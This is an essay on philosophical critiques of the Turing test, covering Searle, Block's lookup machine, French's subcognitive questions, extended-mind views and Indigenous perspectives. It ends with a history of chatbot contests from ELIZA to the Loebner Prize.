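This is a sharp either-or distinction, but not one between humans and machines. Searle thought that machines could obviously think, because people are machines that do, and he allowed that Martians made of different stuff might think as well. But he denied that anything could understand merely by running a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target was functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, not what it is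 made of.

### Block's lookup machine

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) groups Searle and Block as critics who claim that even non-intelligent systems could pass the test. But Block's claim is much narrower. He thinks some symbol-manipulating machines could be intelligent, and argues only that one extremely simple kind could converse perfectly without being intelligent.

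In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block began by making the test as strong as he could. He removed the judge, because a simple program may fool judges, or judges may reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. He also required a capacity to reply sensibly instead of a single success, so that a lucky run would not count. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all.

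He then describes a machine. English has a limited number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Suppose programmers list every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence in it. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and continues in the same way.

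Block argues as follows:

1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything said to it for an hour.
2. All it does is look up sentences, so it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
3. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. His best illustration is a man called Jones, who seems brilliant when he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but is copying each grandmaster's moves into the game against the other. Learning this changes our opinion of Jones, even though his moves are the same. Block rules out only the lookup machine's way of producing replies, so intelligent beings need not process information as humans do. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call friendly Martians unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms turned out to be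 very different from ours.

#### How the table grows

The machine needs less storage if the programmers write a single reply to each remark, given everything said before it. Suppose that an interrogator can choose from only 100 remarks at each turn. The table needs 100 replies for a conversation of one exchange. For two exchanges it needs those 100 and another 100 × 100, which makes 10,100, and for three it needs 1,010,100. In general, with $b$ possible remarks and $n$ exchanges, the number of replies is

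$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^n = \frac{b^{n+1} - b}{b - 1}.$$

Ten exchanges would take about $10^{20}$ replies. If all eight billion people alive wrote one reply every second, they would finish in about 400 years. Adding an eleventh exchange would increase that to about 40,000 years.

Real interrogators have far more than 100 remarks to choose from. Block cites an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences twenty words long and supposes, quite arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are

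$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing one reply for each remark helps, because the interrogator supplies only half the sentences, but that still leaves about $10^{750}$ branches.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer in every conceivable case, including cases that could never arise. Nobody could run a mile in a minute, but a definition of "runner" that excluded someone who did would be a bad one. Block also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the table could fit into a space the size of a head.

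This argument works against a definition of intelligence, but it is much weaker against someone who treats a pass as a practical reason to believe that a machine is intelligent. A bank can accept a banknote even though a perfect forgery is conceivable, if making the forgery would take more paper than there is in the universe. Since Turing was not offering a definition, Copeland and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argue that his claim had to be true only in the actual world, where no such table exists.

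#### Replies from physical limits

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calculates that the table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe. He assumes that the interrogator can type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, which gives about $3 \times 10^{367}$ possible inputs for a single turn. The observable universe has room for only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubes with sides of one Planck length (about $10^{-35}$ metres). Even if each cube could hold an entry, the first turn alone would need more than $10^{182}$ universes.

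The limit can also be expressed as a time. Suppose that the interrogator produces 200 words a minute, with five letters to a word and one bit of information per letter, a low figure that allows for how predictable English is. That comes to about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible inputs doubles nearly seventeen times every second. Since $2 \times 10^{185}$ is about $2^{616}$, the table would fill the observable universe after

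$$\frac{616}{16.7} \approx 37 \text{ seconds}.$$

Shieber had made an estimate of this kind based on the age of the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he shortened it by allowing for communication time, since a machine that has to answer promptly can't use a reply stored light years away. His blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) concludes that a memorising machine could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

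Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, so a pass can't prove intelligence by logic alone. But he thinks a machine of ordinary size that converses well for an hour can't be reading from a complete table, so it must be working out at least some of its replies. For the same reason, the language models that now pass five-minute tests can't be looking up whole conversations. This removes Block's counterexample in practice, but as Shieber acknowledges, it doesn't show that every machine that works out its replies is intelligent.

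Block answers, correctly, that anyone who rules out his machine because of its size has already agreed that the inner workings matter, which was his main point. He also answers that programmers might shrink the table until it was feasible, for example by limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or by combining a small table with some conversational tricks. McDermott replies that nobody has ever shown how to do this. A short list of tricks would make no real difference to a table this large, and a programmer who did shrink it enough would have to solve the hard problems of language and knowledge along the way, so it would no longer be obvious that the machine was stupid.

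McDermott also questions whether the full table is mindless. Suppose researchers had a program that modelled a human mind, and another program automatically rewrote it, step by step, as a table giving the same replies. If we would call the original intelligent, McDermott sees no good reason to deny that the rewritten version is too. He thinks people are misled because they look at the trivial lookup program and ignore the table, much as defenders of the systems reply think Searle looked only at the man. His argument gives a reason to doubt Block's toaster remark, which is an intuition. It doesn't prove that the table is intelligent, and Jones's chess still suggests that it matters where the thinking was done.

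Block asks whether his machine has any thought or reason at all, which is a yes-or-no question. But his explanation of what it lacks makes a sharp answer harder to defend. He says its processing isn't "rich" enough, and admits he can't say much about what richness is. Engineers could build a series of machines between one that stores every reply and one that works out every reply, and Block gives no way to tell where in the series intelligence begins.

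### French's seagulls

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as staying up, because clouds and balloons do that, or as having wings and feathers, because penguins have both but can't fly. They give up on a definition and devise a test. They watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, and may carry out any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine flies.

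Anything that passes the seagull test certainly flies, but helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats, beetles and hummingbirds all fail it, even though they fly too. The philosophers say that failure proves nothing, so an inventor whose aeroplane fails still doesn't know whether it flies. French concludes that they have a test for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", and that the Turing test is likewise a test for intelligence as practised by human beings.

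Turing himself raised the possibility of machines that think very differently from people. French goes further, arguing that an interrogator could catch such a machine with ordinary questions. He calls these questions subcognitive because the answers depend on the network of unconscious associations that people build over a lifetime.

One example uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The day before the test, the interrogator measures this effect for many pairs of words in a group of volunteers. During the test she gives both players the same task and judges the one whose times are closer to the volunteers' average to be the human.

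Because reaction times might seem unrelated to intelligence, French also offers questions that look more reasonable, in which the players rate things from 0 to 10. They might rate how good "Flugblogs" is as a name for a breakfast cereal, or how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most English speakers find Flugblogs a terrible name for a cereal because it brings to mind words like "ugh" and "blob". Flugly suits a teddy bear because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", and even "ugly" seems endearing in a toy. These words are in no dictionary, and far too many like them could be invented for a programmer to prepare an answer to each one.

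The same thing happens with everyday words. French asks for ratings of dry leaves as hiding places, radios as musical instruments and pens as weapons. He would give dry leaves about a 4. A definition of dry leaves doesn't mention hiding, but anyone who remembers children playing in a pile of them will see the connection.

French doubts that the testers could ban such questions. A test limited to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" would not reveal much intelligence. To find out whether a player can make analogies, enjoy a joke or judge a line of poetry, testers have to ask about things that depend on the same associations. These questions would also reveal differences between bodies. French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would all be different for it, and its associations would reveal the difference,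 although nobody thinks that intelligence depends on where one's eyes are. French's main point in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) is that typed questions can reveal physical differences that the screen was supposed to hide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the charge of chauvinism beside the point, because Turing never made passing the test a necessary condition for intelligence. But French, like his islanders, doesn't take failure as proof that the ability is missing. He objects that a test almost every intelligent thing would fail is of little use for studying intelligence.

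French's argument therefore doesn't refute Turing's claim that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. French even holds that a machine that passed would necessarily be intelligent, which Block denies. If Block's programmers recorded how Aunt Bertha would rate Flugly, and how long she would take to recognise "butter", their machine would pass a test made up of French's questions too, even though, unlike Aunt Bertha, it would never have experienced anything.

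There is less support for French's prediction that no machine could pass without having lived as we do. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) used a simple algorithm to show that a computer without a body can answer such questions from statistics about text. This is plausible because people who have hidden in piles of leaves also write about it. The later success of language models in tests with ordinary interrogators also counts against French, who thought that any reasonable set of questions would expose the computer. But the interrogator he imagined was much better prepared, because she had a survey of human answers. It would take experiments to find out whether models share people's word associations closely enough to fool her. She might also choose a machine that had learned the average associations over a real person with unusual ones.

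French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, accepted that large amounts of data might soon let computers answer many questions about people's feelings and reactions that had once been hopeless for them. He still expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable future, because there would always be another odd question about having a body. One of his examples relies on the fact that people can't separate their ring fingers when they press their palms together with the middle fingers folded down. But he no longer thought it worth trying to build a machine that could answer such questions. He wanted computers that would admit to being computers and still be good to talk to about romantic poetry or the financial crisis, much as a priest who has never married can give useful advice about marriage. He expected people eventually to concede that such machines understand things, even if not the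 way we do.

Of the three philosophers, French moves furthest from the either-or comparison. He complains that the test "admits of no degrees", while intelligence does, since spiders have a little, sparrows have more, and dogs and monkeys have more still. He proposes studying how well a system forms categories, learns new concepts, adapts old ones and makes analogies. A machine could do well at some of these and badly at others.

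### A pass as evidence

Shieber compares two ways of thinking about intelligence. Critics of the test treat intelligence like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can fake the symptoms to stay off school. Defenders treat it like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say he is only pretending to be fluent.

On Moor's view, a pass is inductive evidence of thinking, so a defender of the test doesn't have to choose the Italian model. A machine's conversation can be a good reason to believe that the machine thinks, even if thinking is as hidden as the cause of a cold.

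Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this works. Let $T$ stand for "the machine thinks". Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } T \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid T)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } T)}.$$

The left side is the odds that the machine thinks, given that it has passed the test. The right side is the odds before the test, multiplied by how many times more likely a thinking machine is to pass than an unthinking one.

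Suppose there is a 10 per cent probability that a machine thinks. Suppose also that French is right that most thinking machines would fail, so that only 5 per cent of them pass, compared with just 0.1 per cent of unthinking machines. A thinking machine is then 50 times as likely to pass as an unthinking one, and a pass raises the probability that the machine thinks from 10 to about 85 per cent. A failure lowers it only to 9.6 per cent. In practice, then, success can be enough even though failure shows almost nothing.

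The result depends heavily on how often unthinking machines pass. If interrogators were so easily fooled that 5 per cent of unthinking machines passed too, a pass would be no evidence. This is a reason to use longer tests and more demanding interrogators. Further passes add to the evidence, but each multiplies the odds by less than 50, because a trick that fools one interrogator will probably fool the next. Varying the subjects and the interrogators is therefore better than repeating the same short chat.

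Block's machine would pass the test every time, so no amount of conversation could distinguish it from a thinker. But physical limits give us an excellent reason to think nobody has built one, so its possibility in principle barely weakens passing as evidence of thinking.

Searle's position is harder to fit in, and it is closer to Moor's than one might expect. He says that if a robot behaved just like a person, and we knew nothing more about it, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind. He would withdraw that judgement if he learned that a formal program accounted for all its behaviour. Moor can agree that opening the machine might change our minds, but he and Searle disagree about whether finding a program inside should do so. Someone who is certain that no program can produce understanding gives $T$ a probability of zero for any machine known to work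 that way, and the formula then keeps it at zero however well the machine talks.

*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* raises a different objection, that Turing was interested in what intelligence is as well as how to detect it, but on Moor's reading we learn only that success in the game indicates intelligence. This is true, but many useful tests have the same limitation. A thermometer can indicate a fever without explaining what a fever is. Moor's reading makes our confidence a matter of degree, and leaves open whether $T$ is something a machine either has or lacks, as Searle thought, or can have more or less of, as French thought.

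## Philosophers who reject the dividing line between human and machine

Searle, Block and French disagreed about what passing or failing the test would show about a machine, but all three imagined people on one side and the system under test on the other. Other writers question that division. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers think a person's mind can include a notebook. Katherine Hayles thinks the interrogator has joined with a machine before asking the first question. Four Indigenous scholars and artists consider how people might treat machines as relatives.

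### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's rotation is part of the player's thinking, they see no reason to exclude the rotation on the screen merely because it happens outside the skull.

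Philosophers call the general rule the parity principle. When a part of the world does something that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the exhibition too, looks up the address, and goes to 53rd Street. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

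1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind, because the information was there when she needed it and guided what she did.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook is there when he needs it and guides what he does in the same way.
3. What makes information a belief is the role it plays, and it can play that role outside the body.
4. Therefore, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

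One could object that before Otto looked in his notebook, he believed only that the address was in it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a needless step to the explanation of almost everything Otto does, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that the two men's beliefs differ because their notebooks do. The objector can reply that the men came to differ only when they read the two addresses, so the example supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

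Four features make the notebook a clear case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers think the fourth feature is debatable, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. As a case loses these features, the word "belief" gradually fits it less well, and intermediate cases may have no definite answer. They allow that another person could serve the same purpose as the notebook. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered a name, and in crowded hotel lobbies his wife, who rarely forgot one, recognised people for him.

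The argument resembles the systems reply to Searle, but Clark and Chalmers claim less. They say that the notebook extends a mind Otto already has, not that consciousness spreads into the notebook, so their argument gives no reason to think that a machine has a mind of its own.

The parity principle also relies on a human standard, because under it we judge a process by what we would say about it if it went on in a human head. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a "second wave" of extended-mind theorists dropped the requirement that a tool should work like a brain. A tool can instead complement the brain, as paper does in long multiplication by keeping the columns of figures in place while the person multiplies one pair of digits at a time. Clark has taken this view too. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes him and Robert Wilson on inner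 and outer contributions that are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary".

### The pencil that thought

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa describe the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of concluding that an object is part of a mind because it is closely connected to that mind. They illustrate it by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and giving the answer they imagine from Clark: "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." A close connection isn't enough to make one thing part of another, since nerve cells make a muscle contract but aren't part of the muscle.

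For Adams and Aizawa, whether something counts as thinking depends on the nature of the process. They hold that thinking must involve states with non-derived content, their term for meaning that doesn't come from convention. The word "dog" and the writing in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers use words that way, but nobody had to agree on what a thought about a dog would mean. They add that brains process information on different principles from DVD players and digital cameras. Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that minds could in principle extend beyond the head and deny only that any do.

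Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that the two sides have largely misunderstood each other, and that the requirement about content rules out extended minds only if one adds implausible claims. In a passage that Adams and Aizawa quote, he argues that the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram show what two sets have in common only by convention, yet someone who pictures them while solving a problem is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains only how the person came to have such an image. Nobody could picture a car before someone had invented cars, but that doesn't make the meaning of the mental picture a convention.

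They may be right about the circles. But they also say they never required every part of a thought to have non-derived content, and Clark can use this to reply. If only part of the process must have non-derived content, Otto's brain could supply that part and the notebook could supply the rest.

The joke about the pencil doesn't fairly represent Clark and Chalmers's argument. A single brain cell doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, though it belongs to a brain that does. Clark and Chalmers also argued from what the notebook does for Otto, not just from his connection to it. Adams and Aizawa raise a stronger objection when they ask what makes any process a case of thinking, because the parity principle relies only on what we would readily call thinking. They admit that psychology has no settled answer. Until it does, both sides can agree that Otto finds the museum with the notebook's help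 and still disagree about whether the notebook is part of his mind.

### Language models as notebooks, and as Otto

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not count as part of anyone's mind, unless that person relied on computers unusually heavily, used them easily and trusted them. Many people now use chatbots in roughly that way. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, nevertheless argue that a language model doesn't meet the trust condition if its user is sensible. Otto, in Clark and Chalmers's example, doesn't check his notebook, but people ought to check what a model writes, so the model is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this means that someone who believes everything a chatbot writes has a better claim to an extended mind than someone who uses it carefully.

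The condition makes most sense for stored beliefs like Otto's. Someone who drafts a letter with a chatbot, keeping one sentence and deleting the next, is more like the Tetris player, who turns a shape to see whether it fits. That looks like thinking with a tool, even though the writer doesn't trust it. Margondai and colleagues themselves prefer the term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which doesn't require automatic acceptance. Because such a tool, unlike a notebook, adapts to its user, the user's own skill may decline, and someone could manipulate the user through the tool. According to New Scientist, Clark has the more practical worry that people who extend their minds into online services are vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

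In all these cases a person is at the centre. Clark made this point in 2008, writing that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound" (quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*). In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model could be at the centre instead.

They built a system called Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words. A program divided the text into passages and turned each one into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. When a user asked a question, the program converted it the same way, found the closest passages (20 paragraphs in one version), and gave them to an OpenAI language model along with the question. The model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name when it didn't have the passages, and described the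 man with the notebook when it did.

Digital Andy resembles Otto, since both look things up in a store outside their own networks, but Smart and colleagues found two differences. The first is that the model's own network already held some of the material. When they withheld the passages but told it to impersonate Clark, it still identified Otto correctly. They don't think this matters much, because Inga could also use a notebook for an address she remembered, and her use of it would still be like Otto's. The more serious difference is that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas a separate program searched for the model and gave it the results. One could as easily call the model part of the program's extended mind. They conclude that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, although they disagreed among themselves about how much the second difference matters. That difference disappears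 in newer models that decide when to search.

### Hayles and the missing body

Hayles opens *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) by asking the reader to imagine being the interrogator, alone in a dim room with two computer terminals. She claims that the test performs an "erasure of embodiment", so that intelligence becomes a matter of manipulating symbols rather than living and acting in the world with a body. She traces this idea from Turing to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who proposed nearly four decades later that a person's identity is a pattern of information and imagined downloading it into a computer.

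Turing's paper partly supports Hayles. Turing liked the game because it drew "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in "artificial flesh". But he could hide the body from the judge without claiming that thought doesn't need one, just as orchestras audition violinists behind a screen even though violinists need their bodies to play. At the end of the paper, he suggested that one way to educate a machine might be to buy it the best possible sense organs and then teach it English. If French is right that typed answers reveal what sort of body a player has, keeping the players out of sight also hides less than either Turing or Hayles supposed.

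Hayles also argues that the test changes the interrogator. She distinguishes the "enacted" body, which sits in the other room, from the "represented" body, which exists only as words on the screen. Because the interrogator has to match the two and can get it wrong, Hayles concludes that they no longer belong together naturally and that technology now connects them. She compares the test to a magic trick, in which the important move comes while the audience is looking elsewhere. While readers concentrate on which player is the machine, the interrogator's wishes and perceptions are already running through a circuit that includes a machine. Whatever the answer, Hayles writes, "you have already become posthuman". She also applies this argument to the man-and-woman version of the game, which Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges had dismissed as a red herring.

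Turing comes closest to this view in his 1948 remark that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind. That makes the interrogator part of what the test measures. But nothing in the 1950 paper suggests that typing to a machine changes the person typing, and the interrogator's question is just as clear when the two are connected in a circuit. A doctor examining a patient over a video link is also in a circuit with the patient, and the two roles remain distinct.

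*Misidentification's Promise* argues similarly that the test, though often invoked to keep humans and non-humans apart, also makes both categories less stable because an interrogator can mistake one for the other. But a mistake doesn't always make a category less stable. Someone who bites into a wax apple learns nothing new about what apples are. Frequent mistakes by careful interrogators do show that conversation is no longer a good way to tell people from machines, and anyone who had defined people by their conversation, as Descartes nearly did, would need another definition.

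### Machines as kin

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) responds to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had proposed "extended intelligence". Lewis and colleagues thought this idea was too narrow because it still put human flourishing first. They wanted to find a place for AI in a "circle of relationships" that already includes animals, rocks and winds. They stress that there is no single Indigenous way of knowing, and that none of them speaks for a whole community. Three of the four then write separately.

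Noelani Arista writes from the traditions of the kānaka maoli, the Hawaiian people. She calls AI "ʻĀIna", a play on *ʻāina*, the word for land, and suggests treating it as people should treat everything that nourishes them. She tells how a sacred child called Hāloa was stillborn, and kalo (taro), the Hawaiians' main food, grew from his buried body. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when poi, which is made from kalo, is on the table. Arista judges a relationship by whether it is *pono*, which she translates as correct, harmonious, balanced and beneficial. Nobody can assess this by looking at one party's benefit alone. If people treat AI as a tool or a slave, only its developers gain wealth and *mana* (power, life force or prestige), and that upsets the balance among people as well.

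Archer Pechawis writes as a nēhiyaw, or Plains Cree person, mostly about future conscious machines. The Cree language makes its own either-or distinction by classing everything as animate or inanimate, but the line doesn't run between people and machines. A record player is animate, while a record, a radio and a television are inanimate, and certain toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Neither class is better, and both have a place in the circle of kinship, *wahkohtowin*.

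Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, whether that circle could include AIs. Goulet replied that he would address a younger one as *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister". He would accept one himself, but added that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. At a dinner party in early 2018, however, most of Pechawis's guests, mainly Native people from several nations, opposed the idea, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that AI was already an exploitative, capitalist technology. Pechawis considers such fears well grounded, but he believes that in Cree understanding these machines are kin.

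Suzanne Kite writes from Lakota thought, in which stones are ancestors that see, know and speak. Breath and spirit come from a powerful entity, Tákuškaŋškaŋ, and people can't create them. Kite therefore asks whether machines already contain spirits from elsewhere, rather than when engineers will make a machine conscious. An AI is made of materials from the earth, so a relationship with it includes the stones and the mines they came from. She takes the *huŋká*, a ceremony for making relatives, as a model because it requires generosity, including gifts and a feast. She doesn't argue about which entities "display enough intelligence to deserve relationships", because she says the question is irrelevant from a Lakota standpoint.

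A machine has to earn Turing's polite convention through conversation, whereas Kite would begin with respect and set no test. Her approach avoids ranking, but it leaves people with hard decisions. Goulet's giraffe shows that even someone who accepts a machine as a relative has to work out what he owes it, and Lewis and colleagues say they don't know whether their frameworks can become general guidelines. Readers who don't share the cosmologies may also find little reason to accept machines as kin, though Arista's complaint about who gains from AI is easier to accept without those beliefs.

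### Who is in the other seat?

In a three-party test, a person might work out every answer together with a language model while a second model answers alone. If the person relies on the first model as closely as Otto relies on his notebook, then on Clark and Chalmers's account the person and that model form a single thinker. The interrogator must still call one participant human and the other a machine, even though the participant called human would be partly machine.

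The testers could ban outside help, but if the player were Otto, this would take away part of his memory. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. The testers could also keep the forced choice and ask only which seat has a living body in it. The answer would be clear, but it would no longer separate human thinking from machine thinking.

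None of the three positions can be used to judge how capable a machine is. Otto's twin has a notebook that sends him to the wrong street, but it counts as part of his mind just as Otto's notebook counts as part of Otto's. Hayles's interrogator is part of the circuit however well the machine performs. Kite would respect even a stone, so that respect doesn't depend on ability either. A lawyer deciding whether to let a chatbot check contracts would still have to test it on some contracts and count its mistakes.

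## Chatbot contests, from ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. Twenty-five years later, programs that used much the same tricks competed for a yearly prize based on Turing's test. In 2014, the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot had passed the test.

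### How ELIZA turned sentences into questions

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared his program to a foreigner who has a good ear but knows only a few words of English. If someone says "I am" followed by something unintelligible, the foreigner can seem sympathetic by asking "How long have you been" and then repeating the sounds.

ELIZA scans each sentence for keywords, picks the one its script ranks highest, and applies a rule attached to that word. The rule has a template that splits the sentence into pieces and a recipe that builds a reply from some of them. If a user types "I am worried about my exams", ELIZA swaps the pronouns to get "you are worried about your exams". A template finds the words "you are", and the recipe puts everything after them behind the stock opening "How long have you been", which produces "How long have you been worried about your exams?" If the user had typed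 a nonsense word such as "blurked" instead of "worried", the recipe would have copied it into the reply in the same way.

The next time the same template fits, ELIZA uses the next recipe on its list, so it doesn't repeat itself immediately. When it finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on", or returns to a sentence it stored earlier. A user who typed "My brother never studies" might read, several lines later, "Earlier you said your brother never studies". ELIZA stored the sentence only because it contained the word "my", but the reply makes it seem to have been thinking about the brother.

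Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which Weizenbaum called "a striking form of Turing's test". The habit of reading understanding into a program's simple output is now known as the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum encouraged it by having ELIZA respond like a psychotherapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users likewise credited the program with knowledge and insight it lacked.

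But they were not interrogators in Turing's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a machine in his test has to withstand questioning by someone who knows that one of the players is a machine. Someone telling ELIZA about her mother isn't trying to expose it as a machine. Turing knew about the effect before it had a name. Gonçalves quotes his 1948 remark that playing chess against a paper machine feels like a contest with something alive.

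### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for the Loebner Prize. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, he wrote that scientists and philosophers had discussed the Turing test for decades, but nobody had taken steps to hold one. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber (1994), who described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, was a referee in the room where the human players sat. Ned Block was a referee in the judges' room, and Weizenbaum was on the prize committee.

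The committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human under open questioning, so it added two restrictions. Each player talked about a single topic, chosen by the player or its programmer, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond the ability to type, and the committee chose people with no expertise in computer science.

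Each judge ranked all the players from least to most human-like and then drew a line across the ranking to separate the machines from the people. The ranking decided who won the prize, and the line was only for information.

Faulty equipment kept out two of the four human players, leaving two people and six programs, and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven. Joseph Weintraub's program PC Therapist won with the topic "whimsical conversation". Five of the ten judges classified it as human, and one newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel". But on average the judges ranked both people above all six programs, so the ranking was much less favorable to PC Therapist than the either-or result.

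The missing players may also have helped the programs. The committee had told the judges that at least two players were human. Once only two people remained, a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to call at least one program human to reach two. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

PC Therapist used ELIZA's methods, often badly. When a judge wrote "Now I think I'm ready for some fun", it asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". Its topic was whimsy, which excused such replies because nonsense could pass as a joke. Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, but they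 would expect irrelevant answers from someone with paranoia. Weizenbaum responded with a parody that offered a typewriter connected to no computer as a model of a patient who never responds.

After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, then asking the same question several times, but the rule against trickery forbade both.

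The limit on topics worked badly too. A judge asked Cynthia Clay, who was talking about Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees couldn't agree on whether this was a question about Shakespeare. Clay said it was because he brooded, and went back to the plays.

### Bigger springs

Shieber thinks a technology prize works only if it has a clear purpose and the task is just beyond what engineers can do. The Kremer Prize, which a British industrialist founded in 1959 for human-powered flight over a set course, met both conditions, and a team won it in 1977. He asks the reader to imagine a similar prize in 1492, awarded every year. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in twelve months, so the next year's competitors build bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the committee's head announces that human flight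 has made little progress, although Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and birds the whole time.

After the 1991 contest, Epstein announced that the field had made little progress in the twenty-five years since ELIZA. Shieber answered that the progress lay in many small results that no contest entry would display. The second contest supported his view, because Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

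The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the Loebner Prize "obnoxious and stupid", according to Salon (2003), and offered cash to anyone who could persuade Loebner to abolish it. Techdirt's *Artificial Stupidity* (2003) puts the sum at $100 and recounts how the offer made Minsky a "co-sponsor" of the prize. But Minsky had praised Turing's 1950 paper, calling it "brilliant" in 1967.

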